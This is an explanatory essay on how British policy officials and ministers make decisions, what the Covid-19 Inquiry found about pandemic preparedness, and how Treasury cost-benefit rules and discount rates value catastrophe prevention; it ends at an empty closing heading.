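# Policy careers in government and catastrophic risk: how officials work, how governments decide, and how either can be improved

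## What do policy officials do, and what does improving government decisions mean?

Policy officials are the civil servants who work out what a government could do about a problem, advise the politicians who choose, and then carry out the decision. A small number of them work on catastrophic risk, the chance of an event that could kill a large share of a population or cripple a society. The usual examples are pandemics, nuclear war and accidents with advanced artificial intelligence. Some of these events could end in human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, and the chance of that is called existential risk. Writers disagree about how severe an event must be to count as catastrophic, but most would exclude a flood that kills hundreds and include an engineered virus that spread around the world before there was a vaccine.

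Charities, companies and scientists can reduce these dangers, but only a government can order a quarantine, close a dangerous laboratory by law or agree to limit its own nuclear weapons. Governments also pay for protection that few people will buy before a crisis, such as stockpiles of masks. *Policy-oriented government jobs*, a profile from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, says that the British government controlled a budget of about £800 billion a year and made laws for 65 million people, based on figures from before 2020.

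People who want governments to handle catastrophic risks better have taken two approaches. Some join the civil service and work directly on those risks. Others try to improve how governments make decisions on any subject.

### Ministers and officials

A British minister is a politician who heads or helps run a department and takes its decisions. Officials, meaning civil servants of every grade, advise ministers and run the department day to day. They keep their posts when the government changes, and must carry out decisions whether or not they agree with them.

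The arrangement goes back to an 1854 report by Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan, who wanted recruitment by examination and promotion on merit to replace patronage. Romeo (2026), in *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service*, a lecture she gave as Cabinet Secretary, the most senior British official, also picked out a 1943 court case that established the Carltona principle, under which the law treats an official's decision as the minister's own. No minister could personally sign every licence a department issues, so officials sign in the minister's name and the minister answers to Parliament for the result. Yong (2025), in *Bureaucracy and Distrust*, argues that ministers' accountability to Parliament is still the dominant constitutional principle behind officials' work, and that officials' primary duty is therefore to support the government in office.

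The UK Government's *Civil Service code*, which is part of every official's contract, sets out four values. Integrity means putting the obligations of public service above personal interests, and honesty means being truthful and open. Objectivity means basing advice and decisions on rigorous analysis of the evidence. Impartiality means acting only on the merits of the case and serving governments of different parties equally well. The government first published a code in 1996. The UK Parliament's *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* put the four values into statute, and the Institute for Government, a London think tank, points out that only another act could remove them.

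For anyone who hopes to change policy from inside, the two most important rules in the government's Code are that officials must not ignore inconvenient facts when they advise, and must not frustrate a policy once ministers have decided on it. An official who thinks a minister is wrong to cancel a pandemic programme can therefore use all the available evidence to argue against the cancellation, but must help to carry it out if the minister goes ahead. An official who thinks an instruction breaches the Code can complain to a manager and eventually to the Civil Service Commission, an outside body. If they still cannot carry out the instruction, they have to resign.

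Ministers, in turn, must give "fair consideration and due weight" to impartial advice under the October 2025 text of the UK Government's *Ministerial Code*, which leaves them free to reject it. Some ministers welcome such advice much more than others. In *Ten years on from the vote to leave the EU* (Brecknell, 2026), current and former officials described a period after 2016 in which ministers came to see challenge as defiance. One recalled that in 2017 a team decided its briefing for incoming ministers had to sound entirely in favour of Brexit. These are recollections from a bitter time, and some come from people who had been treated as defiant themselves, but they show that officials do not always give frank advice, despite their duty to do so.

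Few civil servants do this kind of work. The Institute for Government's *Civil service staff numbers* reports 523,185 full-time-equivalent civil service posts in June 2026, excluding police officers, teachers and health service staff. More than half of civil servants hold front-line jobs such as prison officer or Jobcentre adviser, according to the Institute for Government's *What do civil servants do?*. The policy profession, which groups people who develop policy, had about 36,000 members at the end of 2025, up from 17,000 nine years earlier, according to Brecknell. That is roughly one civil servant in fourteen, which probably overstates how many write policy, because staff who run ministers' offices tend to count as policy officials too.

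### One decision, from draft to delivery

Suppose a team in the health department wants Britain to stockpile masks, gowns and gloves for the next pandemic. The example is invented, but the procedure is the one departments follow as of late 2026.

The Institute for Government's *Making decisions in government*, a guide for new ministers, describes three usual ways a decision begins: a minister states an aim and officials work up options, a problem rises through the department until someone senior has to settle it, or an outside event forces a choice. In a year without an outbreak, it may be that none of these happens. An official's first use of discretion is therefore deciding whether and when to raise an issue, before anyone has written a paper on it. The week after a frightening outbreak abroad would be a good time.

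A Grade 7, a middle-ranking official who often leads one area of policy, then writes a draft. In its *Policy profession standards*, the Civil Service Policy Profession expects someone at this level to define the problem in simple terms, test options against agreed criteria and guard against groupthink. These are training standards, so they are weak evidence of how officials draft under time pressure. The drafter has more freedom here than at any later stage. Defining the problem as a shortage of masks leads to a stockpile, while defining it as a shortage of factories able to make masks quickly may lead to standby contracts with manufacturers. The drafter also chooses which disease to plan for and how many weeks the stock should last, and the minister may never learn that these were choices.

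Economists in the department next express the costs and benefits in money. Whether a stockpile for a rare event can pass this cost-benefit test depends heavily on the government's rules for valuing lives and the future. The economists have discretion over the assumptions, such as the yearly chance of a severe pandemic. Halving that chance roughly halves the expected benefit.

Lawyers also review the proposal, since a supplier who loses the contract might sue. The *Attorney General's Legal Guidance* (2026) has them rate the chance that a challenge would succeed as low (under 30 per cent), medium low (30 to 50), medium high (50 to 70) or high (over 70). They separately estimate how likely anyone is to sue and how much damage a case would do, and they suggest ways to lower the risk. They must call the plan unlawful only when there is no "tenable" argument for it, meaning one that a government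 lawyer could properly put to a court. If there is one, they have to tell the minister that the decision is a proper one to take, even if the government would probably lose.

This shift is recent. Under the previous Attorney General, Lord Hermer, the guidance treated relying on a merely tenable argument as a last resort (Institute for Government, *New government, new legal risk guidance*). On 7 September 2026, three senior ministers wrote to all their colleagues that it can be right to act at high legal risk (UK Government, *The Simplification and Agency of Government*, 2026). They also told departments to stop holding formal consultations out of habit, so the stockpile team would consult only where the law or fairness required it, or where ministers saw a good case for it. The lawyer still judges the percentage, but it is now less likely to stop a plan.

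HM Treasury's *Treasury Approvals Process for projects and programmes*, updated in April 2026, also requires a department to get Treasury approval for any project whose whole-life cost exceeds the department's limit, and for anything novel, contentious or likely to commit future budgets. Whole-life cost is a demanding measure for a stockpile because it includes years of warehouse rent and the disposal of masks that expire unused. Before the proposal leaves the department, its accounting officer, normally the permanent secretary who is its top official, must judge whether the spending is regular (within the law and Parliament's authority), proper, good value and feasible. The accounting officer is personally accountable to Parliament for that value.

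The department makes its argument in a business case, usually in three stages. The strategic outline case explains why change is needed and cuts a long list of options to a short one. The outline business case settles on a preferred option, and the full business case fixes the commercial and financial terms after procurement. The Treasury aims to reply to a formal submission within 28 days. The Treasury team that oversees the department's spending chooses how each case is reviewed. It reviews most cases at its desks and sends riskier ones to a panel. Treasury ministers routinely let officials approve cases. One Treasury official told 80,000 Hours that she had determined how £250 million was spent in her area by influencing senior officials, at a time when ministers were examining only larger sums. This is her own account of her influence, but it is consistent with the procedure.

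Officials can use a faster process for urgent needs, running steps in parallel. The Treasury's example is the response to a global pandemic. A mask stockpile ordered when there is no emergency, and masks are cheap, would normally go through the ordinary process.

All this work ends up in a submission, a short paper that officials write to get a decision from a minister. It explains why the minister has to decide, gives the risks and benefits of several options, recommends one and leaves the evidence to annexes. The minister may have to consider the stockpile more than once, because the department should usually have Treasury approval for its first business case before it announces anything. In writing the submission, the drafter's discretion lies in choosing the options. A drafter who puts the preferred stockpile between a token one and an absurdly large one has already made most of the decision.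 Civil Service World's *Submissions of authority* found that in practice a submission was "far closer to a fait accompli" than to a neutral paper.

Other people handle the paper before the minister does. Private office, the small group of officials who run the minister's day, may add a summary. David Davis, Brexit secretary from 2016 to 2018, complained to the Institute for Government about getting a paper with a two-page summary, a one-page summary on top of that, and an illegible handwritten note on top of both, which he called "information control". Special advisers, whom ministers bring in for political advice, also read submissions and can ask officials to change them early on. A former adviser told the Institute for Government that on nights with some 80 decisions to get through, it was tempting to assume a paper would get the same answer as a similar one from three months earlier.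 A stockpile proposal could be misjudged in this way if it looked like last year's rejected funding bid.

The minister can approve the recommendation, pick another option or ask for more work. The decision can be quick. Tracey Crouch, a junior minister from 2015 to 2018, recalled discussing a matter in the morning and deciding by the evening. But care homes and prisons would need the masks too, so other departments have to agree. The minister writes to the members of the relevant Cabinet committee, a group of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government, and anyone who objects writes to its chair. Officials usually draft these letters, so they do much of the bargaining. If the accounting officer has concluded that the purchase is poor value but the minister still wants to go ahead, the accounting officer asks for a formal written order. The UK Government's *Ministerial Directions*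 collects these orders, which departments normally publish.

Once a minister has decided to stockpile masks, officials have to carry out the decision. They write the specification, choose the supplier under procurement rules, find the warehouses and set the schedule for replacing old stock. If nobody replaces the masks on time, they will be useless when the pandemic comes. Officials also decide which delays are worth reporting to their superiors, and the minister will see little of this work. Kenneth Clarke, a minister under several prime ministers, told the Institute for Government that he had to check within a month whether anybody had acted on a decision.

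In the United States the same proposal would go through different people. A new president fills the upper layers of each department with political appointees, around 4,000 across the government, so a career official usually has several more of them as superiors than a British official does. Congress also writes much of the detail that British departments settle for themselves. It approves the money, often for named purposes, and can specify in law what a stockpile should contain. Parliament rarely rewrites a British government's plans to that extent when the government has a majority in the House of Commons, so the British submission carries more weight. In Washington, staff who work for members and committees of Congress do some of the equivalent drafting.

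### How better decisions became a cause

A policy can go wrong at many points between draft and warehouse without anyone acting in bad faith, and so can decisions on any other subject. In 2017 the researcher Jess Whittlestone based a profile for 80,000 Hours, "improving institutional decision-making", on this problem. She argued that better decisions in important institutions could help with almost every other problem, and ranked the subject among the most pressing to work on. Her readers came largely from effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence to try to work out how to do the most good.

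Interest grew slowly. In 2021, three volunteers, Moss, Clayton and Green, set out plans for a working group. A Facebook group that Moss had started in 2018 had nearly 900 members, but the three found no organisation coordinating the field. They proposed to rank the world's most important institutions, review which interventions had good evidence, and write a research agenda. The working group later became the Effective Institutions Project.

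They also tried to define the phrase. They took key institutions to mean centrally managed bodies that can allocate disproportionate funds or set rules and norms that affect many lives. For decisions, they used a list of six components from decision professionals: framing the decision, defining goals, generating options, gathering information, reasoning soundly and committing to action. The stockpile involves all six, from the choice between masks and factories (framing) to the replacement of old stock (commitment). They defined improving decisions as making the most important ones both technically better and more aligned with the values of effective altruism.

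The part about values matters because a government can reason very well towards a bad end, and people dispute how much good better reasoning does on its own. It is also hard to reconcile with a civil service career. A campaigner may try to change what a government wants, while a British official may set out the interests of future generations in a submission but has to help the elected government pursue its own goals.

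One commenter thought the plan should have started with how to improve institutions and only then looked at their decisions, which might give different answers. Moss replied that he had seen the inside of dozens of organisations with training and career tracks for strategy, operations and research, but none for making decisions. The group had not settled whether its work should cover parliaments, or how far upstream of a decision it should reach.

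The current profile, 80,000 Hours' *Improving decision making in key institutions*, is labelled "shallow" and is more cautious than Whittlestone's. 80,000 Hours thinks the work may be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but is less confident about it than about other areas, partly because the people it consulted disagreed a lot about what to do. The candidates include forecasting, prediction markets (where people bet on future events), structured techniques for group judgement, governance of companies with dangerous technologies, and government reforms such as new voting systems or offices that represent future people. 80,000 Hours guesses that between about 100 and 1,000 people work full time on the kinds of intervention it finds most exciting. That guess is probably a few years old, since the profile's sample forecasting question is whether the war in Ukraine would end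 in 2023.

80,000 Hours also raises the objection that some improvements should happen on their own. Companies would profit from better forecasts, so the market might already have spread the methods if they worked. 80,000 Hours gives this objection some weight for forecasting and prediction markets, but much less for reforms that would make governments consider future generations, which no company has a reason to pay for. It is more concerned about adoption. Institutions have sometimes taken up better methods, but it is hard to get others to follow when the benefits are difficult to demonstrate and the people in charge have little reason to change. It also concedes that someone who already knows which problem matters most might do better to work on that problem directly.

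## Why do governments prepare badly for rare disasters?

Better decision-making methods will help with catastrophic risks only if poor methods are what holds governments back. A government may be unprepared because nobody in it understood the danger, or because preparing brings no reward to the ministers and officials who would have to do it, even if they understand the danger well. Better analysis can correct ignorance, but a government that neglects a danger it understands needs different incentives, such as public deadlines or an outside body that checks the work.

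The fullest evidence on one government comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry that can legally compel testimony and documents, chaired by the former Court of Appeal judge Heather Hallett. In her first report, *Module 1 report*, Hallett (2024) drew on 68 witnesses and more than 18,000 documents to examine how Britain had prepared before January 2020. She concluded that it had prepared for the wrong pandemic. A few months before Covid-19 appeared, Britain had ranked second in the world on the Global Health Security Index, which compares countries' readiness for outbreaks.

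### Who gains from preparation

Politicians who want votes have a reason to spend on disaster relief, because it reaches people when they are in trouble and reporters are watching, while a flood defence that works produces no news. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combined American records of natural disasters, government spending and elections from 1988 to 2004, and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for spending on preparedness. It also estimated that $1 of preparedness was worth about $15 in avoided future damage. *Disaster Relief Helps the Incumbent* (Malhotra, 2012) put the effect of doubling relief payments before an election at about half a per cent on the incumbent's vote share.

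These figures have weaknesses. Presidents do not hand out relief at random, and places that receive more may differ in other ways that affect their votes. The $15 is an average, so if governments fund the best projects first, the next dollar would save less. It is also unclear why preparedness earned no votes. Voters may have preferred relief, or they may never have heard of programmes they would have supported. Publicity might help in the second case but would achieve little in the first. For this reason, later researchers have asked people directly about their spending preferences.

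Short terms of office further weaken the incentive to prepare. In 2018 officials told Britain's new health secretary that the chance of an influenza pandemic was about 3 per cent a year, an estimate based on three pandemics in the twentieth century. At that rate, a minister who stays two years has a 6 per cent chance of facing one, and a government that lasts five years has a 14 per cent chance. Over thirty years the chance is 60 per cent. So a minister who pays for masks today will probably leave office before anyone needs them.

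The arithmetic is persuasive, but there is little direct evidence. Hallett's main criticism of the turnover of ministers and officials was that newcomers did not know what earlier exercises had found. Longer terms might help, but Jeremy Hunt was health secretary for almost six years while the government's pandemic plan went out of date, and he could not remember anyone advising him to update it.

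Some of the benefits of preparing also go to foreigners or to people not yet born. Britain has under 1 per cent of the world's population, so most of the people it would protect by stopping an outbreak early live elsewhere. A country that reports an outbreak promptly helps others but risks economic damage and stigma, and Hallett found little or no incentive for countries to report. Later generations have no vote, and they will probably pay much of the bill for Covid-19, which cost the British government an estimated £376 billion or more. Departments pay for preparation out of this year's budget, while a government in an emergency can borrow. That makes waiting look cheaper than it is, though nobody has measured how much this influenced British ministers.

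### What Britain planned for

British planning began with a list of possible emergencies. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government, compiled a classified assessment every few years, and from 2008 published a version called the National Risk Register. For each danger, officials wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible version of the event, and estimated its likelihood and impact. Departments used these scenarios to decide what to prepare for.

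Britain's 2019 risk assessment included only two scenarios for infectious disease. In one, pandemic influenza made 32.8 million people ill and killed 820,000. In the other, an emerging disease other than influenza caused 2,000 casualties and 200 deaths. Officials modelled the second on the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus that never became a pandemic. Neither scenario covered a new virus other than influenza that spread as widely as pandemic influenza, which is what happened with Covid-19. By June 2023, official British figures linked Covid-19 to more than 225,000 deaths.

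The two death tolls were not comparable, because officials left countermeasures out of the influenza scenario but assumed in the smaller one that contact tracing would control the outbreak. The scientific committee that advised on the smaller scenario in 2013 said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond an outbreak of that kind. Hallett called the health department's reliance on SARS alone a significant error. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the assessments, told the Inquiry that the unit did not have the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios.

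Britain's pandemic plan was an influenza strategy that the health department published in 2011 and had not revised when Covid-19 arrived. It allowed for half the population falling ill and 2.5 per cent of those dying, or about 837,500 people at Britain's 2020 population. The planners thought they almost certainly could not stop a new virus at the border or within the country, so they concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead and gave little thought to preventing infections. When ministers heard that Britain was well prepared, it meant that the country was supposed to be able to manage deaths on this scale.

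The government largely abandoned the strategy in early 2020. Matt Hancock, who was health secretary at the time, later told the Inquiry that its doctrine was flawed, though he had been in charge of it for 18 months.

South Korea and Taiwan had prepared differently. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, South Korea built spare isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. Taiwan, which had suffered from SARS, could trace and quarantine contacts within days. The British health department knew it might have to quarantine large numbers of people, and its board discussed the problem in September 2016. Officials had begun a project on East Asian quarantine methods, but the department suspended it to make room for other work and had not restarted it by 2020.

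### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016 more than 950 people from central government, the health service, local emergency groups and six prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of an influenza pandemic. The scenario began in the pandemic's seventh week, with up to half the population affected and between 200,000 and 400,000 excess deaths. The organisers recorded 22 lessons, including that hospitals and social care had too little spare capacity. They concluded that Britain's plans and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic.

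Four months later a committee of ministers discussed the danger. Theresa May, then prime minister, called pandemic influenza the country's greatest risk, and the committee asked for a wider set of scenarios and for work on more radical ways to control transmission. Nobody mentioned the main conclusion of the exercise. The committee never met again. A board of officials took over the follow-up, but its work plan left out both the scenarios and the radical measures.

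The board did not meet for a year from November 2018. Much of its staff time had gone to Operation Yellowhammer, the government's planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. In June 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete.

Brexit does not fully explain the delay, because the programme had already missed its original deadline of early 2018, and Hallett judged that it would have finished late in any case. Since 2009 the Cabinet Office had moved people between tasks in response to at least 32 emergencies. Dealing with a flood this week will take priority over planning for a pandemic with no known date, and the same officials often did both jobs. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister during Yellowhammer, argued that the operation had left the country "match fit" for Covid-19 because the government had recruited about 15,000 staff whom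 it could redeploy. Those staff probably helped with the response, but they did not finish the pandemic plans.

Secrecy removed another source of pressure. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, received the Cygnus report only in 2020, after another body went to court. Members of Parliament and journalists who did not know what the work was could hardly ask why it was late. Hallett called the secrecy only a possible cause, which seems right, since publicity would not have supplied the missing staff.

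Participants began the exercise in week seven, so they never practised stopping the virus early on. The exercise's lessons on hospitals and care homes would still have been useful in any pandemic, as would earlier warnings about protective equipment. According to The Irish Times' *UK’s NHS ‘teetered on brink of collapse’ during Covid pandemic, inquiry finds* (2026), the third report found that there was too little of this equipment at the start. Britain did hold stockpiles, but Hancock described trouble getting them out quickly. The top official at the health department said that the country as a whole never ran out but that some places had shortages.

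### A danger too large for one department

Britain assigned each danger to a lead department. The health department was responsible for pandemics but could not order much of what a pandemic would require. Health checks at the border needed the Home Office. Paying people to stay at home needed the Treasury, which planned only for financial and economic emergencies. George Osborne, Chancellor from 2010 to 2016, said that as far as he knew no Western finance ministry had planned for a population staying at home for months.

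Each of these departments could reasonably leave preparation to others, because it would have used the department's own budget and staff while the health department took the credit or the blame. Emma Reed, the health official responsible for pandemic preparedness from 2018, said that nobody had discussed quarantine or contact tracing with her. A government review in 2022 found that departments were sometimes reluctant to take responsibility for new kinds of crisis, and that the Cabinet Office was sometimes reluctant to hand it over. Hallett found no single body responsible for checking whether the whole system was ready.

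### Advisers who shared an assumption

Nine witnesses and a professional institute attributed part of the failure to groupthink, in which members of a group come to think about the same things in the same way. The witnesses included David Cameron, the former prime minister, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer. Hallett agreed in part, finding that ministers, officials and scientists had shared the mistaken beliefs that Britain was well prepared and that preparing for influenza would be enough for any pandemic. She also found that they had not examined in advance how well measures such as quarantine would work.

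Two witnesses rejected the explanation: Jenny Harries, then head of the UK Health Security Agency, and Claas Kirchhelle, an expert on public health structures. Kirchhelle thought the weaknesses were well known by 2020 and warnings had failed because official memory was selective. Good evidence supports his view. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to Cameron in 2013 that officials used the risk assessment unevenly when deciding how to prevent emergencies. He raised the point with the Cabinet Office twice in 2014 and later said he had begun to sound like a broken record.

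The way the government asked for advice probably explains more than pressure to conform does. Peter Horby, who chaired the government's expert group on new respiratory viruses, said the health department set the group's agenda and did not encourage members to go beyond it. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on the group, had assumed that other committees were covering what hers was not. An earlier chair, Jonathan Van-Tam, thought a government committee should answer only the questions put to it. Whitty said he would have been surprised if, between emergencies, scientists had raised something as drastic as a lockdown without a senior politician asking them to. Scientists in this position could have had doubts that nobody heard.

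The word "groupthink" is also convenient for witnesses who held office, because it spreads the blame across everyone. Hallett said that the term on its own only describes an outcome, and she held the leaders of the responsible organisations mainly at fault.

### The decisions of 2020

Because the plans had left out compulsory restrictions, ministers had to devise them during the outbreak. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist, told the Inquiry that the government had no guidelines on when to impose a lockdown and no clear expectation of what one would achieve. Hallett's *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* examines the choices that the governments in London, Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast made between January 2020 and May 2022. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) summarises her verdict as "too little, too late".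 She thought the lockdowns saved lives but became inevitable only because of what the four governments had done and failed to do. The governments outside London had relied too much on the British government to lead.

On 16 March 2020 the British government advised people to limit contact, and a week later it made this compulsory. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reported modelling which suggested that about 23,000 fewer people would have died in England in the first wave if the compulsory lockdown had begun on 16 March or immediately afterwards. The estimate covers deaths up to 1 July 2020, according to *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes* (2025), a summary by barristers at Garden Court North Chambers.

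That number depends on how fast the virus was spreading and on how much people had already changed their behaviour. If infections double every four days, locking down a week earlier means starting with 70 per cent fewer of them, and if they double every seven days, 50 per cent fewer. Many people also stayed at home after the advice of 16 March, and the more they did so, the less difference a legal order would have made that week. The count ends in July, so it leaves out any deaths that an earlier lockdown would only have postponed until later, and it also leaves out the harm that lockdowns did. These objections make the exact figure doubtful, but they do not overturn the finding that delay during rapid growth caused many deaths.

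Britain also had an alternative to locking down on 16 March. In the Inquiry's view, as reported by AFP (Kapoor, 2025), bringing in restrictions sooner might have avoided lockdowns altogether. Ministers would have had to act on much weaker evidence, which would have been easier if someone had worked out the options in advance.

### What the government has changed

Hallett made ten recommendations in 2024. Five dealt with the machinery of planning:

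- a single Cabinet-level committee for emergencies that affect the whole country, with one group of senior officials under it
- leadership by the Cabinet Office in place of a lead department
- a range of scenarios for each danger
- a new strategy, reassessed at least every three years
- better data, with research studies designed in advance

The government had already made some progress. In 2022 it set up a ministerial committee on resilience, though without the health secretary, and added more general pandemic scenarios to its risk assessment. But in July 2024 individual departments were still in charge of the risks allocated to them, and the 2011 influenza strategy remained unchanged.

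Another three recommendations would make neglect more visible: a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, published findings and action plans after every exercise, and regular reports to Parliament. Britain held a national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in the autumn of 2025. In its mid-2025 update, the UK Government (2025) marked the recommendation on reports to Parliament as closed, but not the one on publishing findings and action plans.

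The last two recommendations were for regular red teams, made up of outsiders who attack official plans to find their weaknesses, and for an independent body, set up by law, to advise on preparedness and assess it. In January 2025 the government agreed "broadly" with the report but avoided several proposals, including the independent body, which Hallett had called the most important, according to *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* (Markson, 2025). Both recommendations were still open in mid-2025. In December 2025 the government ran a pilot in which outside experts carried out a structured review and wrote a report, according to the Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026). The pilot goes some way towards both recommendations, but it has no legal protection and ministers can decline to repeat it.

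The second report added 19 recommendations, mostly on clarifying who takes decisions in an emergency. Jones (2026), the minister responsible, published the government's response on 25 March. The Cabinet Office now publishes progress on both reports in an online dashboard, *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025). Bereaved families run their own, Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK's *Inquiry Recommendations Tracker*, which rates each recommendation from "on track" to "rejected". They built it because earlier inquiries into healthcare scandals had led to few completed reforms, partly, in their view, because ministers were under little pressure.

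Critics doubt that Britain is safer. In April 2026 a solicitor for more than 7,000 bereaved families said the country was less able to make vaccines than at the start of the pandemic, and in a poll 69 per cent of health service staff were not confident that it could deal with another one. International Business Times UK's *Why the UK is Now Less Equipped for a Pandemic* reported both. Neither the solicitor's claim nor the poll measures readiness, though officials could check vaccine capacity.

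### Ignorance, incentives and other countries

Britain's lack of a scenario for a coronavirus that spread like influenza was mainly a failure of knowledge. A red team might well have raised the possibility, and a wider set of scenarios would have forced officials to consider it. Most of the other failures look like failures of incentive. The health department knew that it had not finished acting on most of the lessons of Exercise Cygnus, that its strategy needed revision and that its quarantine project had stopped. Cygnus had already done much of what people hope a red team would do. Published deadlines, staff who cannot be moved to the next crisis, and an assessor who can embarrass ministers are more promising remedies for that kind of neglect than red teams. The two kinds of failure overlap, since advisers overlooked possibilities partly because they were not rewarded for raising them.

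Evidence about one country's planning for one danger gives only limited support to a claim about governments in general. The Inquiry was held because a disaster happened, and dangers that governments handle well don't lead to inquiries. Its witnesses also knew the outcome when they explained their choices. Two of its expert witnesses thought it unreasonable to expect full readiness for an unknown virus on this scale, and Hallett accepted that preparation has proper limits. Governments are sometimes right not to prepare for a rare danger, because the money could save more lives elsewhere.

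The problem seems to be wider than Britain. Experts across the West also ranked influenza as the greatest large-scale health emergency, and the American voting data show a similar neglect of preparation in a different political system and for a different kind of disaster. But those data are only indirect evidence about rare events, because hurricanes and floods are far more common than pandemics.

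South Korea and Taiwan show that governments can prepare, at least soon after an outbreak of their own. Two countries are too few to tell how much of their success came from that experience and how much from geography or earlier investment. If experience matters most, governments will pay the least attention to dangers that have never occurred. Pandemics were easier to prepare for than most rare disasters, because influenza had been at the top of Britain's risk assessments since 2005.

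Armies are the main counterexample, since countries pay for them through decades of peace. Patrick Vallance, Walport's successor as chief scientific adviser, told the Inquiry that nobody calls the money wasted when there has been no war. Defence has a department of its own, permanent staff and an enemy that voters can picture. Before 2020, pandemic preparedness in Britain had a small team that the government could reassign whenever something more urgent came up.

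## When is preventing a catastrophe worth the money under a government's own rules?

British officials who want money for pandemic preparedness have to show that it would be good value. The method comes from HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the manual departments must follow when appraising any significant spending. Officials compare a shortlist of options with carrying on as before. For each option, they subtract the costs to society from the benefits, in pounds, to get its net present social value, and divide the benefits by the costs to get its benefit-cost ratio.

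Ministers don't have to pick the option with the highest ratio of benefits to costs, and officials must report effects that nobody can price. But a proposal whose benefits fall short of its costs is hard to justify. The Treasury defines social value as value to UK residents, so lives a programme saves abroad count for little in its appraisal.

### Pricing a disaster and a death

The expected cost of a disaster is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do:

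expected cost per year = yearly probability × cost if it happens

A disaster with a 1-in-100 chance each year and a cost of £200 billion, about half of what Covid-19 cost the British government, has an expected cost of £2 billion a year. This is an average over many years, in most of which the cost is zero. A programme is worth only the part of the expected cost that it removes:

value per year = fall in yearly probability × cost if it happens

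A measure that cuts the annual chance of a £200 billion catastrophe by a tenth, from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, is worth £200 million a year before discounting. A government should buy it for £150 million a year and refuse it at £250 million.

To include deaths in these sums, officials use the value of a statistical life, the sum a government is willing to spend to prevent one expected death. Economists work it out from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk:

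value of a statistical life = amount a person will pay ÷ reduction in that person's risk of death

If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. British departments use roughly that figure, which goes back to surveys in the 1990s that asked people about road safety. The US Department of Transportation used $13.7 million for 2024, based on studies of the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. That is about five times the British figure, so a life-saving programme that passes an American cost-benefit test can fail a British one. Americans' higher incomes explain only part of the gap.

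### Discounting

Officials mark down future costs and benefits by a yearly percentage, the discount rate. A benefit B that arrives in t years has a present value of

present value = B ÷ (1 + r)^t

where r is the rate. In February 2026 HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) built the British rate from four numbers:

r = δ + L + μg = 0.5% + 1.0% + (1.0 × 2.0%) = 3.5%

Here δ is impatience, the preference for having things sooner, and L is an allowance for catastrophes and other unpredictable events. The last term is there because people will probably be richer in future, so an extra pound will matter less to them. In that term, g is the expected growth in consumption per person, and μ measures how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as people get richer.

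At a constant discount rate of 3.5 per cent, £1 billion of damage avoided 50 years from now counts for £179 million today. The Treasury's schedule lowers the rate to 3.0 per cent after year 30 and 2.5 per cent after year 75 to reflect uncertainty about growth. The drop after year 30 raises the figure to £197 million.

In the Budget of 28 October 2026 the government cut the headline discount rate to 3 per cent, the first significant change in about 25 years, according to the University of York (2026). The aim was to give transport, housing and social infrastructure a "fairer hearing", Parashuraman reported for Reuters. The independent review behind the change, Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), gave catastrophes a good deal of attention, though they were not the motive for the cut. It recommended 3 per cent for the first 30 years and 2.5 per cent for the next 45.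 It also proposed a much lower rate for "social insurance", meaning projects that pay off most when society is in serious trouble, such as pandemic preparedness.

The old rule discounted future benefits partly because a catastrophe might wipe them out. That makes sense for a railway, which earns less in a depression, but masks are most valuable during a catastrophe, when people are poorer and each pound of help matters more. For projects like this, Freeman and Groom would therefore replace the 1 per cent allowance with minus 0.5 per cent, giving a discount rate of 1.5 per cent for the first 30 years and 1 per cent for the next 45. Departments would have to persuade the Treasury to allow the lower rate in each case. The government accepted 15 of their 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

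American discount rates have moved the other way. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending and regulation for the president, sets them in two circulars, A-4 for regulations and A-94 for spending. In 2023 the Biden administration replaced A-4's rates of 3 and 7 per cent with a single rate of 2 per cent, according to *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by the environmental group EDGI. OMB withdrew that version in February 2025 and restored the 2003 one, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Two months later its director reinstated the 1992 text of A-94 (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). That text has a standard rate of 7 per cent, an estimate of what the money would have earned in private investment.

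| Rule | Present value of 1 billion in 50 years |
| --- | --- |
| US, 7% | 34 million |
| Constant 3.5% | 179 million |
| Britain, February 2026 schedule | 197 million |
| Constant 3% | 228 million |
| Freeman and Groom, standard projects | 251 million |
| US, 2% (withdrawn) | 372 million |
| Freeman and Groom, social insurance | 524 million |

The choice of discount rate matters much less for a danger that could strike next year. A programme with benefits of £200 million a year for 30 years has a present value of £3.9 billion at 3 per cent and £2.5 billion even at 7 per cent. Pandemics and nuclear war are such dangers, so discounting is a weaker excuse for neglecting them than it first seems.

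Britain's February rules also had a separate discount rate of 1.5 per cent for lives and health, because a year of life does not become less valuable as people get richer. A death prevented in 50 years' time therefore counted for about half as much as one prevented today, while money in 50 years' time counted for a fifth as much as money today. Freeman and Groom would drop the separate rate and let the value of health rise with incomes, which they think would make little difference to the results.

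### The mask stockpile

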